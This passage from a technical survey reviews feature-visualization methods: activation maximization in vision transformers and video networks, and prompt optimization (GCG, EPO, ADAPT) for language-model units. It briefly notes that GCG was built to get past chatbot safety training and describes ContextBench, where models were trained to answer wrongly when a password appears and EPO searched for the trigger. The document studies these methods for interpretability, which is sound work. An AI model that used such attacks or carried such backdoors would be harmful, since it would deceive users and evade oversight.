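The claim that all patches end up with roughly the same information is slightly too strong, because two different vectors can lead to the same class. In *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers to predict a patch's position from its vector. These were nearly perfect in early layers and still about 20% accurate in the deepest ones, both in a supervised ViT-B/16 and in DINOv2. The class token may also do more before the last block than Ghiasi and colleagues suggest, since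 isolating it lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, though some of that drop may come from inserting an unfamiliar vector.

In the last block, a unit's value at any patch already depends on the whole image, so maximizing it at one patch doesn't confine its pattern to a known place, as maximizing a single convolutional neuron would. The activation map also no longer helps locate the feature. For example, one last-block unit responded to shopping carts, but its map was fairly uniform over the entire photograph. A last-block unit is closer to a class logit than to a detector that the network applies at every position. Block 11 or earlier is a better choice for visualizing parts or textures.

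### Abstract concepts in CLIP

Ghiasi and colleagues also visualized feed-forward units in CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. Some units seemed to respond to a concept rather than one kind of object. The optimized image for one unit in layer 10 resembled skulls and tombstones, and the natural images that activated it most included bloody weapons, zombies and skeletons. Another unit's optimized image showed a disco ball, while its top photographs showed boomboxes, loudspeakers, a record player and a performer. The researchers call these concepts morbidity and music. Other units seemed to correspond to phrases in captions, such as "from above" or "before and after".

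The names depend heavily on the photographs. Someone who saw only the disco ball would have no reason to think of loudspeakers. For another unit, the optimized image showed a crowd of people, but the top photographs contained many copies of other objects, so the unit apparently responds to repetition. An optimized image has to show something concrete, so for a unit that responds to an abstract property, it may show only the strongest example.

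Ghiasi and colleagues didn't find such units in transformers trained only to classify. CLIP's captions may explain the difference, since they can describe a mood or a viewpoint, unlike ImageNet labels, but CLIP also trained on far more varied images. The interpretations rest on a few units and their top ten photographs, which is too little to establish that a unit responds to morbidity in general. A stronger test would measure the unit's response to new photographs of morbid subjects, such as funerals or hearses, and to harmless images with similar colours.

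### What "adjacent layer" means in a transformer

In a convolutional network such as VGG, a layer receives only the previous layer's output, and a weight diagram between adjacent layers covers all its direct inputs. In a transformer, each block adds to the residual stream. If x₀ is a patch's vector at the start, the vector after block L is

x_L = x₀ + Σ_l (attention output of block l + feed-forward output of block l)

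with l running from 1 to L. Anything that block 2 writes can reach block 9 directly, provided that the blocks between them don't cancel it.

Let o_j be the vector that feed-forward unit j adds to the residual stream when it is active, and let r_k be the input weights of feed-forward unit k in a later block. Ignoring the normalization before each layer, the direct connection from j to k at the same patch is the dot product r_k · o_j. ViT-B/16 has about 104 million such connections between consecutive blocks and about 623 million between all pairs of blocks. A diagram limited to consecutive blocks would therefore omit five-sixths of them, as well as everything that attention moves between patches, which depends on the image.

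Snapshots of the stream are also misleading, because they include what earlier blocks added. If a coordinate has the value 10 after block 3 and block 4 adds 0.5, the image optimized for that coordinate after block 4 will mostly reflect the earlier blocks. Ghiasi and colleagues noticed that images for the same coordinate in different layers could look alike for this reason, so the resemblance doesn't mean that block 4 detects the same pattern again. To study block 4 itself, one can maximize what it adds to the stream, much as the study of ResNet18 visualized each channel both before and after the addition.

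### Circuits between snapshots of the stream

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, treat the snapshots as the layers of a simpler network. They train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer and connect the sparse features of one snapshot to those of the next. For an output m, usually a class logit minus the average logit, the importance of a connection from feature u to feature d is

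I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u₀)

where u₀ is the median activation of u over the dataset. If u is 3 above its median, each unit of u raises d by 0.5, and each unit of d raises the logit by 2, the connection has an importance of 3. To build a circuit for one image:

1. Choose the k features in the last layer that matter most to m.
2. Score each feature in the layer before by adding up the importance of its connections to the features already chosen, and keep the top k.
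3. Repeat until the first layer.

The method averages each feature over all patches because a diagram of hundreds of patches would be unreadable. Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, so the method also corrects them with a technique called LibraGrad.

Kim and colleagues tested the circuits on 1,500 ImageNet photographs. Their measure of faithfulness is 0% for an empty circuit and 100% for one that reproduces the full model's output, averaged over circuit sizes:

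| Circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sparse features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Raw coordinates, with all refinements | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Sparse features, without refinements | 64.9% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| Sparse features, with all refinements | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

Anything above 100% counts as 100%, so a circuit that produces too high a logit doesn't lose points. Even so, the large gap between sparse features and raw coordinates suggests that sparse features are the better units for residual-stream circuits.

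Raters who saw a mixture of sparse features and raw coordinates, without knowing which was which, also found the features easier to interpret in every layer. Sixteen non-experts agreed with the researchers. Features in the middle layers were harder to interpret than those in early or late layers, and some responded to things like vanishing points or the gap between two objects.

The raters saw natural images, not optimized ones. Kim and colleagues explain that whole photographs didn't work well for early layers because a feature might respond to only a single patch, so they also showed the top patches. One first-layer feature responded to L-shaped corners, but only when the whole corner lay within one patch. Random shifts during activation maximization could blur such a pattern or hide its dependence on the patch grid, so it would be sensible to compare images made with and without the shifts.

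Replacing the class logit with a feature's activation lets the same method trace how the network computes that feature. The circuit for one detector of arch-shaped curves runs from colour-contrast features to a line detector, then to a simpler curve detector, and finally to the target. InceptionV1 builds curves in a very similar way, although the two networks have quite different architectures. In an early layer, each curve detector prefers one orientation, and together they cover all angles.

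The transformer also has position detectors, which readers familiar with InceptionV1's circuits may not expect. In early layers, these respond to a particular row, column or patch. In one circuit, sharply localized detectors combine into a broader one, which helps another feature respond to the left side of an object. This circuit also depends on an error term, the part of the residual stream that the sparse autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so the explanation is incomplete.

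Activation maximization is unsuitable for a feature that detects only position. The feature's activation depends on where the patch is and hardly at all on the image, so the gradient provides almost no information about how to change the image, and any pattern that appears is likely to be noise. Averaging the feature's activation at each patch over many photographs shows that it detects position. Running this check first would also help with features that combine position and content, because summing over patches hides the effect of position.

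The residual replacement model can't show which attention or feed-forward layers turned lines into curves, because those layers affect the diagram only through the gradients. Many of the most important connections also join features with nearly the same direction, and at least some of these probably represent a feature that stayed in the stream rather than a computation. The circuits can still reveal misleading features, such as a graffiti feature in the circuit for "freight car". Suppressing one such feature in each of seven classes made the model better at telling the real object from a photograph with only the misleading cue. The score for this rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect separation, while accuracy on ImageNet barely changed.

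### Optimizing the same sparse feature in several models

The residual replacement model doesn't include optimized images, but you can optimize images for its features, as *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* does for features of diffusion models. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) trains a shared set of sparse features on the final-layer activations of three vision transformers: DINOv2, SigLIP (a model that matches images with text) and a supervised ViT. During training, the features computed from one model have to reconstruct the activations of all three. The paper then uses MACO to optimize a separate image for the same feature in each model.

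Some shared features responded to curves, animal haunches or faces in crowds. The three images might differ because the models represent the same concept differently, or because the search works better on some models than on others. Restarting the search several times on each model would show how much the images vary within one model.

The shared autoencoder keeps only the features with the largest values at each token. The others have no gradient, so the search should target a feature's value before this selection.

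Thasarathan and colleagues' maps also highlight parts and objects in all three models, even though the features come from the final layer. This suggests that the last block does not erase location completely, so an experimenter should check a late unit's activation map before assuming that it is uniform.

### Visualizing attention heads

Most pictures of attention heads are maps of the patches that receive the most attention. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Fine-Tuned Vision Transformers on Distorted Images* (2025) uses such maps on a network that locates chirps in spectrograms, which are pictures of sound. It calls a head monosemantic if it attends only to the chirp and polysemantic if it also attends to irrelevant regions. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) averages attention maps over a dataset and shows that additional training losses can make heads specialize in different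 regions. These maps show where a head attends, but not which property of the patches it responds to.

Artificial images can help narrow down which parts to visualize. *AttentionViz* (2023) used colour and brightness gradients and found one head that matched patches by hue and another that matched them by brightness. Four heads in the first two layers linked each patch to its left, right, top or bottom neighbour. This approach works well for simple properties the experimenter thinks of in advance.

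Pan and colleagues instead look for pairs of directions. They apply a singular value decomposition to the combined matrix W_qᵀW_k, which splits the attention score between patches i and j into a sum of terms:

score(i, j) = Σ_n σ_n (x_i · u_n)(x_j · v_n)

Each term is a *mode*. Its first direction, u_n, describes what the attending patch contains, and its second, v_n, describes what that patch attends to. σ_n determines how strongly the two directions interact. Rotating the query and key coordinates doesn't change the modes, so they are better targets for visualization than the coordinates.

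For each mode, Pan and colleagues found the highest-scoring photographs in ImageNet and coloured the two kinds of region differently. In one mode of the self-supervised transformer DINO, animal faces attended to eyes, noses and mouths. In another, a fish or other object in someone's hand attended to the person. Early layers of most models mainly connected similar patches, while later layers more often connected different parts, different objects, or an object and its background. The many readable modes are further evidence that poor coordinates, and not only crowding, made the images for queries and keys hard to interpret.

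Doshi and colleagues add a way to tell whether a mode uses position or content. They average a patch's vector over 5,000 photographs, subtract the layer's overall average to get the position component, and treat the rest of the vector as content. In DINOv2, some modes link one kind of content to another, such as ears to snouts. Others link a position to content, such as the left of the image to faces, or one position to another, such as the right of the image to the left. Content accounted for most of the interaction in both DINOv2 and the supervised ViT-B/16. Most modes specialized in one kind of interaction, and so did whole heads.

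Both papers illustrate the modes on natural photographs. Activation maximization could also visualize the modes, but the obvious target, the product (x_i · u_n)(x_j · v_n), has two faults. First, projections of −3 and −2 give the same product as 3 and 2, so the search could end with the opposite of both patterns. Second, the search could raise the score for every patch j equally, which would not change the attention weights. Scores of 16 and 10, for example, produce the same weights as scores of 6 and 0. A better target would require both projections to be positive and subtract the average score over all patches. For modes that depend mainly on content, one could also optimize separate images for u_n and v_n and show them side by side.

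A head's output is a separate target from its attention pattern, because a head can attend to a face and pass on only its colour. *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* reports that head outputs in vision transformers vary along relatively few directions, and that the directions of greatest variation, the principal components, have specialized roles. Maximizing one of these components is more promising than maximizing one of the head's 64 value coordinates, which are as arbitrary as the coordinates of the queries and keys.

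## Optimizing text for the units of a language model

A language model has much the same units as a vision transformer: feed-forward neurons, directions in the residual stream and sparse features. Finding text that excites them is harder than finding images because a small change to a token's vector, its *embedding*, doesn't produce another token. Trying every prompt is also infeasible, since BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ prompts of ten tokens. Many of the prompts that a search finds to excite a unit strongly are gibberish made of word fragments, stray punctuation and several languages.

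### Rounding an optimized embedding

The simplest method ignores the problem until the end:

1. Fill each token position with a random vector.
2. Improve the vectors by gradient ascent, as with pixels.
3. Replace each vector with the nearest token's embedding.
4. Run the model on these tokens and record the activation.

Most of the activation disappears at step 3. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, tried this on a small network trained on photo captions. The optimized vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 with the nearest word, and the rounded text activated the units less than phrases from the captions did.

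Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) compared how strongly optimized vectors and real words activate 924 neurons in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*. They used one-word inputs, so they could also test the whole vocabulary. The optimized vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, while the best real word for each neuron averaged 1.28, or 3% of that. The word closest to each optimized vector had an average similarity to it of 0.124 and was the most activating word for only 0.3% of the neurons.

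A similarity of 0.124 is about what chance would give. In BERT's 768 dimensions, a random direction has a similarity of roughly 0.15 with the closest of 30,522 independent random vectors. BERT's word vectors are correlated, so the true figure is probably lower. Rounding is therefore close to picking a word at random. Even if a neuron's activation depended only on the input's component along one direction, moving to a word vector of equal length would leave only 12% of the activation.

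Baeumel and colleagues conclude that words can't faithfully describe what a neuron encodes, because words activate it so far below its maximum. That conclusion seems too strong. BERT never receives these in-between vectors in normal use, so an activation of 42.5 is like the response to an off-distribution image and may have little to do with how the model handles text.

Poerner and colleagues got further by moving the search gradually toward real words. They used the Gumbel-softmax, as DEXTER does, so each position starts as a weighted mixture of all tokens and ends with nearly all the weight on one. This produced higher activations than searching the captions. For one unit, the best caption phrase, "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", had an activation of 48.4, while the optimized phrase, "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", reached 64.5. Another unit's best caption phrase was about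 horse racing, but its optimized phrase also mentioned motorcycles.

The same approach was unreliable on BERT. *What does BERT dream of?* (Bäuerle and Wexler, 2020) started from sentences that already excited a neuron, and the search often failed even to get back to the original activation. In one run, the best word for the position was "hands", but the search had reduced its weight to almost nothing and couldn't recover it. Another neuron responded strongly to "for" but not to words with similar embeddings, so the search had no gradient to follow.

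### Swapping one token at a time

Later methods keep real tokens throughout and use the gradient only to shortlist replacements. The standard one is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023 as a way to get past the safety training of chatbots. For a hidden unit, it works like this:

1. Start from a prompt of real tokens.
2. Compute the gradient g of the activation with respect to the embedding at each position.
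3. For every token v in the vocabulary, estimate the gain from putting it in place of the current token u as (E_v − E_u) · g, where E_v and E_u are their embeddings.
4. Shortlist the few hundred tokens with the highest estimates at each position, and make a batch of candidate prompts with one random replacement each.
5. Run the model on every candidate and keep the best.
6. Repeat from step 2.

The real runs in step 5 are necessary because the estimate assumes that the activation keeps changing at its current rate all the way to the new token. Suppose the activation rises by 1 per unit of distance, peaks at a distance of 1 and then falls at the same rate. A token at a distance of 3 has an estimated gain of 3, but swapping it in would lower the activation by 1.

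### EPO: a set of prompts from fluent to strong

GCG has no reason to produce readable text. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, therefore maximize

L_λ(t) = a(t) − λH(t), with H(t) = −(1/n) Σ_i log p(t_i | earlier tokens)

Here t is a prompt of n tokens and p is a language model's probability for each token. H is the prompt's *cross-entropy*, which is low when the text is predictable. Its exponential is called perplexity. The right λ varies from unit to unit, so their algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), uses several values at once:

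1. Start with eight random 12-token prompts and eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10.
2. Use the gradient of L_λ to shortlist 512 tokens for each position.
3. Make 32 variants of each prompt, each with one replacement.
4. Run the model on all 256 variants and, for each λ, keep the one with the highest L_λ.
5. Every 30 rounds, discard all prompts but one and rebuild the set from it, which helps the search leave a dead end.
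6. Stop after 300 rounds.

The output is a series of prompts in which more activation costs more fluency. These came from a search for text that makes the language model Pythia-12B predict "dog", with the word itself banned from the prompt:

| Prompt | Perplexity | Lead of "dog" over the next-best logit |
|---|---|---|
| "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a" | 72 | −1.58 |
| "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your" | 91 | 0.97 |
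| "canine not running is shown by 1. >The" | 208 | 3.24 |

A fourth prompt, beginning "canine reading Bh triv", raised the lead to 4.62 at a perplexity of 18,840.

Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on one neuron that responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". The highest activation in a run varied from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single run could easily have missed what the neuron does. The resulting prompts included misspellings like "exmaple" and odd combinations like "example f.ie.", which a dataset search would be unlikely to find. The neuron also responded to many unrelated prompts at activations below 5, and looking only at the strongest prompts would miss these responses.

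EPO also works on sparse features. In *Evolutionary Prompt Optimization for SAE Feature Visualization*, Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024) applied it to GPT-2 Small and Gemma 1 2B. For a GPT-2 feature about legalization, the first attempt gave a mostly readable prompt that activated it more strongly than any example in about 3 million tokens of text. They had labelled one Gemma feature "something is prohibited", but its optimized prompts were mostly about meetings.

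Swapping one token at a time can't easily find a trigger that needs several tokens together. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, trained models to answer questions wrongly when the prompt contained a password, and used EPO to look for prompts that produced wrong answers. EPO found a one-token password in 5.1% of its prompts and never found a password of two or three tokens. Half a password doesn't raise a prompt's score, so the search doesn't favor keeping it. A unit that responds only to a complete phrase would cause the same problem.

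### ADAPT: beam search followed by swaps

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, combine gradient-guided swaps with a search that doesn't need gradients. The second ingredient comes from BEAST, an attack method that builds a prompt by repeatedly adding tokens the model considers likely and keeping the best results. ADAPT has two phases:

1. Start three separate groups of one-token prompts. Lengthen them with likely tokens, at the end or in the middle, and keep the 30 strongest prompts at each step.
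2. Take the best prompts from each group, ten in all, as the starting set.
3. In each round, choose with equal probability between GCG's gradient shortlist and the model's own predictions as the source of new tokens.
4. Make 32 variants of each prompt, run the model on them, and subtract a fluency penalty that is small at first and grows in later rounds.
5. Reserve two places for each group's best prompts. Give the other places to the variants that improve most on their group's previous best, with a limit per group.
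6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for 25 rounds and return the strongest prompt.

Insertions in the middle matter because ADAPT measures the activation at the last token. If a feature responds only to "foo", a search that can only append would produce "foo foo foo" and never improve the earlier words. The separate groups prevent near-copies of one early success from filling the set.

Cardoso and colleagues tested the method on 486 sparse features of Gemma 2 2B, 81 from each of six layers. The features varied in how often they activate, how many different tokens activate them and whether they respond to one token or a whole passage. They measured each prompt's *activation ratio*, which is its activation divided by that of the best dataset example. They also measured its *activation rank* against the top 15 dataset examples, which runs from 1 if it beats them all to 16 if it beats none.

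For example, if the best dataset example reaches 10 and the prompt reaches 12, the ratio is 1.2 and the rank is 1. A prompt can also have a high ratio but a poor rank. If all 15 examples range from 9.5 to 10, a prompt at 9.4 has a ratio of 0.94 but a rank of 16. Both measures also depend on the dataset. If a larger dataset contained an example at 13, the prompt at 12 would have a ratio of 0.92 and a rank of 2.

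ADAPT's mean ratio matched or exceeded that of every other method in all six layers, and EPO did poorly throughout. Among the older methods, GCG was strongest in the early layers and BEAST slightly better in the last ones, which may explain why a combination of the two holds up at every depth. The table compares the methods in pairs and gives the percentage of features on which the first method reached a higher activation than the second:

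| Pair | Features won by the first method (%) |
|---|---|
| ADAPT against BEAST | 84.0 |
| ADAPT against EPO | 78.6 |
| ADAPT against GCG | 70.4 |
| GCG against EPO | 63.2 |
| GCG against BEAST | 56.4 |
| BEAST against EPO | 50.2 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to EPO. It ran for 50 rounds instead of the original 300 and optimized partly for fluency, while the table counts only activation. Graham and colleagues got much better results with EPO on Gemma 2 2B, where it beat the top dataset examples on about 95% of features and GCG on 92%. They used 36-token prompts, 150 rounds and three starting points, and counted the highest activation at any token. Their GCG worked on one prompt at a time, whereas the ADAPT paper reports the best of six. They also compared only reasonably fluent outputs, which excluded most of GCG's. The ranking of the older methods therefore depends heavily on the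 settings, and nobody seems to have tested ADAPT under the more generous ones.

GCG, a simpler method, outperforms ADAPT on nearly 30% of the features. When Cardoso and colleagues used ADAPT to excite two features at once, it worked for some pairs, such as Marvel films and magnets ("Stark magnet"), but failed for others, especially when each feature needed its own specific token in the same place. All the tests used residual-stream features of one small model.

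Some of the difficulty comes from the gradient. In GCG runs, swaps that improved the prompt were spread almost evenly across the gradient's shortlist, although the largest improvements were concentrated near the top. The gradient's estimates also systematically undervalued punctuation and formatting tokens. GCG's results varied by chance as well, with runs from the same starting prompt typically ending 0.2 apart in activation ratio.

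The gradient still guides the search much better than random choice does. Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, used EPO to find prompts that move a model's activations away from a "sycophancy" direction. Llama 3.1 chose the sycophantic answer 72% of the time without any prompt, 68% with prompts found by random swaps, and 50%, the neutral level, with prompts found by gradient-guided swaps.

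### What a fluency penalty hides

A fluency penalty steers the search away from gibberish, but it did not improve the results in two studies. Cardoso and colleagues added penalties of different strengths to GCG on 50 features, chosen to include many difficult ones, and heavier penalties gave lower activations. A moderate penalty also made no clear difference when three people rated how well the prompts revealed a feature's pattern. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) addressed a different task, searching for prompts with the same effect as a given one, and a fluency penalty made the match worse.

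The penalty can also change which trigger the search finds. Suppose that in a 12-token prompt a misspelled word gives an activation of 8 and the correct spelling gives 7.5. The misspelling has a surprisal of 14 nats and the correct spelling 2, with all else equal. At λ = 0.1, the misspelling scores higher, 7.88 to 7.48. At λ = 1, the correct spelling scores higher, 7.33 to 6.83, and the experimenter never learns that the unit responds more strongly to the misspelling. In a 36-token prompt, the misspelling would score higher even at λ = 1, because the penalty is averaged over more tokens. Activations tend to be larger in Gemma's later layers, so a fixed λ is a weaker constraint there.

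Low cross-entropy doesn't always mean that a prompt is readable, either. Graham and colleagues found that it agreed closely with people's fluency ratings on 80 sentences (a rank correlation of 0.94), but very low values often meant that the prompt was repeating a word. Shabalin and colleagues kept getting prompts that began with fragments such as "increa" and "maneu", because Gemma assigns these a high probability at the start of a text and the penalty therefore favoured them. They fixed this by putting the usual opening of a chat before the prompt.

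A penalty makes sense for studying how the unit behaves on ordinary text. Keeping prompts at several values of λ, as EPO does, is better than choosing a single value, because it shows both the ordinary triggers and those the penalty would remove.

### Does a record prompt describe the unit?

Whether optimized text beats every dataset example depends partly on how good the examples are. Thompson and colleagues compared EPO with a search of 100 million tokens of text, using random directions in Pythia's residual stream as targets. EPO did much better when any prompt was allowed. The dataset search did slightly better when they allowed only prompts about as predictable as ordinary text, so EPO's advantage on those directions came from unusual text.

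Unusual text can excite a unit in ways that ordinary text doesn't. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, split the response along feature j's direction into two parts:

a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_i · v_j)

The first part is the feature's own activation. The second is interference from other active features whose directions v_i overlap with v_j. Few features are active at once on natural inputs, so the interference stays small, but a search can find an input that activates many of them together. Suppose a dataset example reaches 10, all from the feature itself, and a prompt reaches 12, with 8 from the feature and 4 from forty others that each have an activation of 1 and an overlap of 0.1. The prompt scores higher but illustrates the feature less well. A sparse autoencoder may filter out some of this interference,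 but it learned to do so on ordinary text.

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) found in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* that optimized prompts consist mainly of punctuation and relatively rare nouns, and that a small subset of the model's activations is enough to distinguish them from natural text.

Even so, many record prompts are informative. In the ADAPT ratings, the great majority of GCG prompts with a ratio above 1 were interpretable, and activation correlated with the rating at 0.645. However, the raters could see the dataset examples and a written explanation, and the top score required a close match with those examples, so a prompt that revealed a new and genuine response would have scored lower. Graham and colleagues give better evidence that optimization can add information. One feature's top dataset examples mostly named recent celebrities, but EPO got higher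 activations from prompts naming famous people from the past. Another feature had a misleading published description, and the optimized prompts showed that it mostly fires on the number "1".

Nobody writes "Example f.ie.", but it suggests that the neuron adds up evidence from several phrases with the same meaning. By contrast, Shabalin and colleagues found the fragment "shenan" in a prompt for a feature that detects repeated tokens. The fragment wasn't repeated, and they suspect it was a side effect of the search.

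Replacing the tokens one at a time helps tell these cases apart. Thompson and colleagues try 32 substitutes at each position and record how far the activation falls. If one or two words account for most of the drop, the experimenter can put them into ordinary sentences and see whether the unit still responds. If every token contributes a little and no natural sentence activates the unit nearly as strongly, interference is the more likely explanation.

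## Optimizing appearance and motion for video models

Gradient ascent works on a video's pixels as it does on an image's, but the time axis adds choices. A unit has an activation at every time step as well as every position, and motion can enter the network either as changing pixels or as a separate input. Smoothness over time also needs its own setting, because a clip can be smooth within each frame and still flicker between frames.

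Maximizing the sum of a unit's activation over time favors repetition, just as summing over positions does. If a unit responds to a drum stroke, the optimized video would probably show continuous drumming. Maximizing the activation at one moment avoids this, but frames that don't affect that activation stay noisy.

*Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied a standard sparse autoencoder to the image model DINOv2, one video frame at a time. The average correlation between a feature's values in consecutive frames was 0.435 before the autoencoder and 0.277 after it. The autoencoder keeps only the strongest features at each token, so a feature for a hand pushing an object may be on in frame 3, off in frame 4 and on again in frame 6. This flicker is another reason to maximize a feature's value before the autoencoder selects the strongest features.

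### Pixels or optical flow

*Optical flow* records how far the content at each pixel moves, horizontally and vertically, from one frame to the next. A *two-stream network* processes colour frames in one stream of layers and flow in another, then combines the two streams. Flow is still used as an input. For example, *Two-Stream temporal transformer for video action classification* (2026) feeds both colour and flow to a video transformer.

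Flow gives the search direct control over motion. To make a patch move three pixels per frame, the search only has to set the patch's flow to 3, whereas with ordinary pixels it would have to redraw the patch in a new place in every frame. However, the optimized flow may be physically impossible. A real patch with a flow of 3 appears three pixels further along in the next frame, but the search can leave it where it is. The flow also doesn't have to match the colour frame.

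Researchers made early optimized images for action classes, but not for hidden channels, with DeepDraw, a gradient-ascent tool for colour images that they adapted to flow. For the class "diving", the image from a network trained on single frames showed mainly water and diving platforms, and the image from its flow counterpart showed wave-like motion. When training instead used moments spread across each whole video, the colour image showed a person in several poses.

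### Separate penalties for space and time

Feichtenhofer, Pinz and colleagues (2018), in *What have we learned from deep representations for action recognition?*, extended the method to hidden channels at every depth. Their main subject was a two-stream version of the convolutional network VGG-16, trained on UCF101, a dataset of short clips in 101 classes of human action. The two streams meet in the last convolutional layer, conv5_fusion. The search starts from noise in both inputs and maximizes

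a_c(x) / (ρ² â_c) − λ_B R_B(x) − λ_TV R_TV(x)

Here a_c(x) is the activation of channel c summed over positions, ρ is the size of its receptive field, and â_c is the channel's highest activation on a validation set. Dividing by â_c puts channels on a common scale, so the same penalties can work for both weak and strong ones.

The penalty R_B keeps values in a normal range. It adds up the cubed length of the colour or flow vector at each pixel and forbids any length above a fixed limit. The other penalty extends total variation to video:

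R_TV(x) = Σ [κ((∂x/∂h)² + (∂x/∂v)²) + χ(∂x/∂t)²]

where h and v are the horizontal and vertical positions and t is time. The weight κ controls smoothness within a frame and χ controls smoothness between frames. Setting κ = χ treats space and time alike. Setting χ = 0 removes the temporal penalty, so the input can change abruptly from frame to frame. Feichtenhofer and colleagues gave this whole penalty ten times as much weight on flow as on colour, because flow is normally smoother. They also shifted the input randomly, by up to the stride of the layer under study. In their main series of images, they kept κ at 1 and set χ for the flow input to 10, 5, 1 and 0.

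### A dot at two speeds

Because the input is flow, the temporal penalty doesn't measure speed directly. For example, in a single row of pixels containing a dot three pixels wide, the flow equals the dot's speed inside the dot and zero outside it.

At one pixel per frame, the flow jumps by 1 at each edge of the dot, which adds 2 to the spatial part of the penalty. In the next frame, the dot has left one pixel and entered another. Both values change by 1, which adds 2 to the temporal part. At three pixels per frame, the two edges add 2 × 3² = 18. The dot leaves three pixels and enters three others, and each value changes by 3, which adds 6 × 3² = 54. With κ = 1, the penalty per frame is:

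| Flow input | χ = 10 | χ = 5 | χ = 1 | χ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot moving one pixel per frame | 22 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Dot moving three pixels per frame | 558 | 288 | 72 | 18 |
| Patch with a flow of 3 that stays in place | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

The total penalty for the faster dot is 25 times that for the slower one at χ = 10 and nine times at χ = 0. Removing the temporal penalty therefore lowers the ratio considerably, but fast motion is still penalized more than slow motion.

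The third row is the impossible case, where the flow indicates movement but the patch never changes position. At χ = 10, its penalty is smaller than the slow dot's. A flow of 3 at every pixel, as when a camera pans across a scene, would have no penalty at any χ. Feichtenhofer and colleagues call χ a slowness parameter, but it favours flow that stays constant at each pixel.

### What the two-stream images showed

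With a strong temporal penalty, maximizing one channel in conv5_fusion produced blobs of different colours in the colour input and round objects moving in straight lines in the flow. Feichtenhofer and colleagues connect this channel with the billiards class. Without the temporal penalty (χ = 0), the flow instead showed a pattern exploding in several directions, as when the cue ball scatters the others. The colour image also gained a black dot surrounded by skin colour, which might be a head, even though the penalty on the colour image had not changed.

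They take this as proof that the channel responds to particular combinations of appearance and motion. That is plausible for a layer that combines the two streams. But colour images also vary between restarts, so the change is weak evidence unless we know how much two runs with the same penalty differ.

Another channel apparently responds to people playing the tabla, a pair of hand drums. With strong smoothing in both space and time, the images showed a skin-coloured blob moving sideways, which might be the drummer's head. At χ = 0, they showed the drum, arm-like shapes and rapid oscillation where the hands would strike. Someone who saw the results from only one setting would describe the channel as detecting either head movements or drumming. Varying χ is useful for this reason, as is varying the fluency penalty in EPO for text.

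The class images helped to explain some of the network's mistakes:

- The network labelled 15% of cello videos as violin. The optimized images emphasized a horizontal alignment for the cello and a vertical one for the violin, and Feichtenhofer and colleagues suggest that the network confuses videos in which the alignment is less distinct. This is the reverse of how players hold the instruments, so the images may show the bows.
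- The network also often confused brushing teeth with shaving a beard. Both images showed a straight object moving near a face, without the details that distinguish a toothbrush from a razor.

Sometimes the images suggested that the network was using an irrelevant cue to reach correct answers. It classified over 90% of the videos correctly for both applying lipstick and applying eye make-up, although the two look very similar. The image for lipstick contained moving eyes. People having their eyes made up keep them still, so the network seems to distinguish the classes partly by eye movement. Freezing the eyes in some lipstick videos would show how much the network depends on this cue.

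### Does the sweep show speed invariance?

In the earlier convolutional layers, lowering χ made the optimized motion faster but left its direction unchanged. Optimizing one channel in the tenth layer, for example, produced blobs moving upwards at every setting. Feichtenhofer and colleagues conclude that the network has learned speed invariance, meaning that a unit responds to motion in a particular direction, whatever its speed.

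The images don't establish this, because a unit with no speed invariance at all could produce the same series. Suppose that a unit's activation is equal to the upward speed s, so that doubling the speed doubles the response. Let the penalty be 0.05(1 + χ)s². The search then maximizes

s − 0.05(1 + χ)s²

and the best speed is 10/(1 + χ). This gives 0.91 at χ = 10, 1.67 at χ = 5, 5 at χ = 1 and 10 at χ = 0. The direction is always upwards and the speed rises as the penalty falls, just as in the published images, but the activation rises elevenfold.

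Feichtenhofer and colleagues say that all the inputs strongly excite the same unit. Their claim would be better supported if they gave the activation at each χ as a fraction of â_c, which their objective already uses. The pictures can't replace those numbers, because the display rescales each clip to its own minimum and maximum. The billiards channel is also an awkward example of invariance, because its motion gets faster and also changes from straight lines to an explosion.

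A direct test would present the same motion at several speeds and record the unit's response. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test for direction. They rendered videos of a single ball with controlled speed and direction, and ran them through V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, two transformers trained on unlabelled video to fill in hidden parts. About a third of the way through V-JEPA 2, many feed-forward units had smooth tuning curves that peaked at one direction and declined gradually on either side. Together, their preferred directions covered the full circle. Sorting the same recordings by speed would show whether each unit's response to its preferred direction stays constant across speeds.

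Joseph and colleagues also found that a simple classifier or regression could decode speed from the earliest layers, but direction of motion only from about a third of the way through. Near that depth, they could still decode the ball's direction of motion until they had removed 40 to 50 independent directions in activation space. When they tried to change the decoded motion, altering one of these activation directions left an average error of more than 80 degrees, while altering all of them reduced it to less than half a degree. Because the representation is spread so widely, even a perfect optimized clip for one unit would show only a small part of how V-JEPA 2 represents direction of motion.

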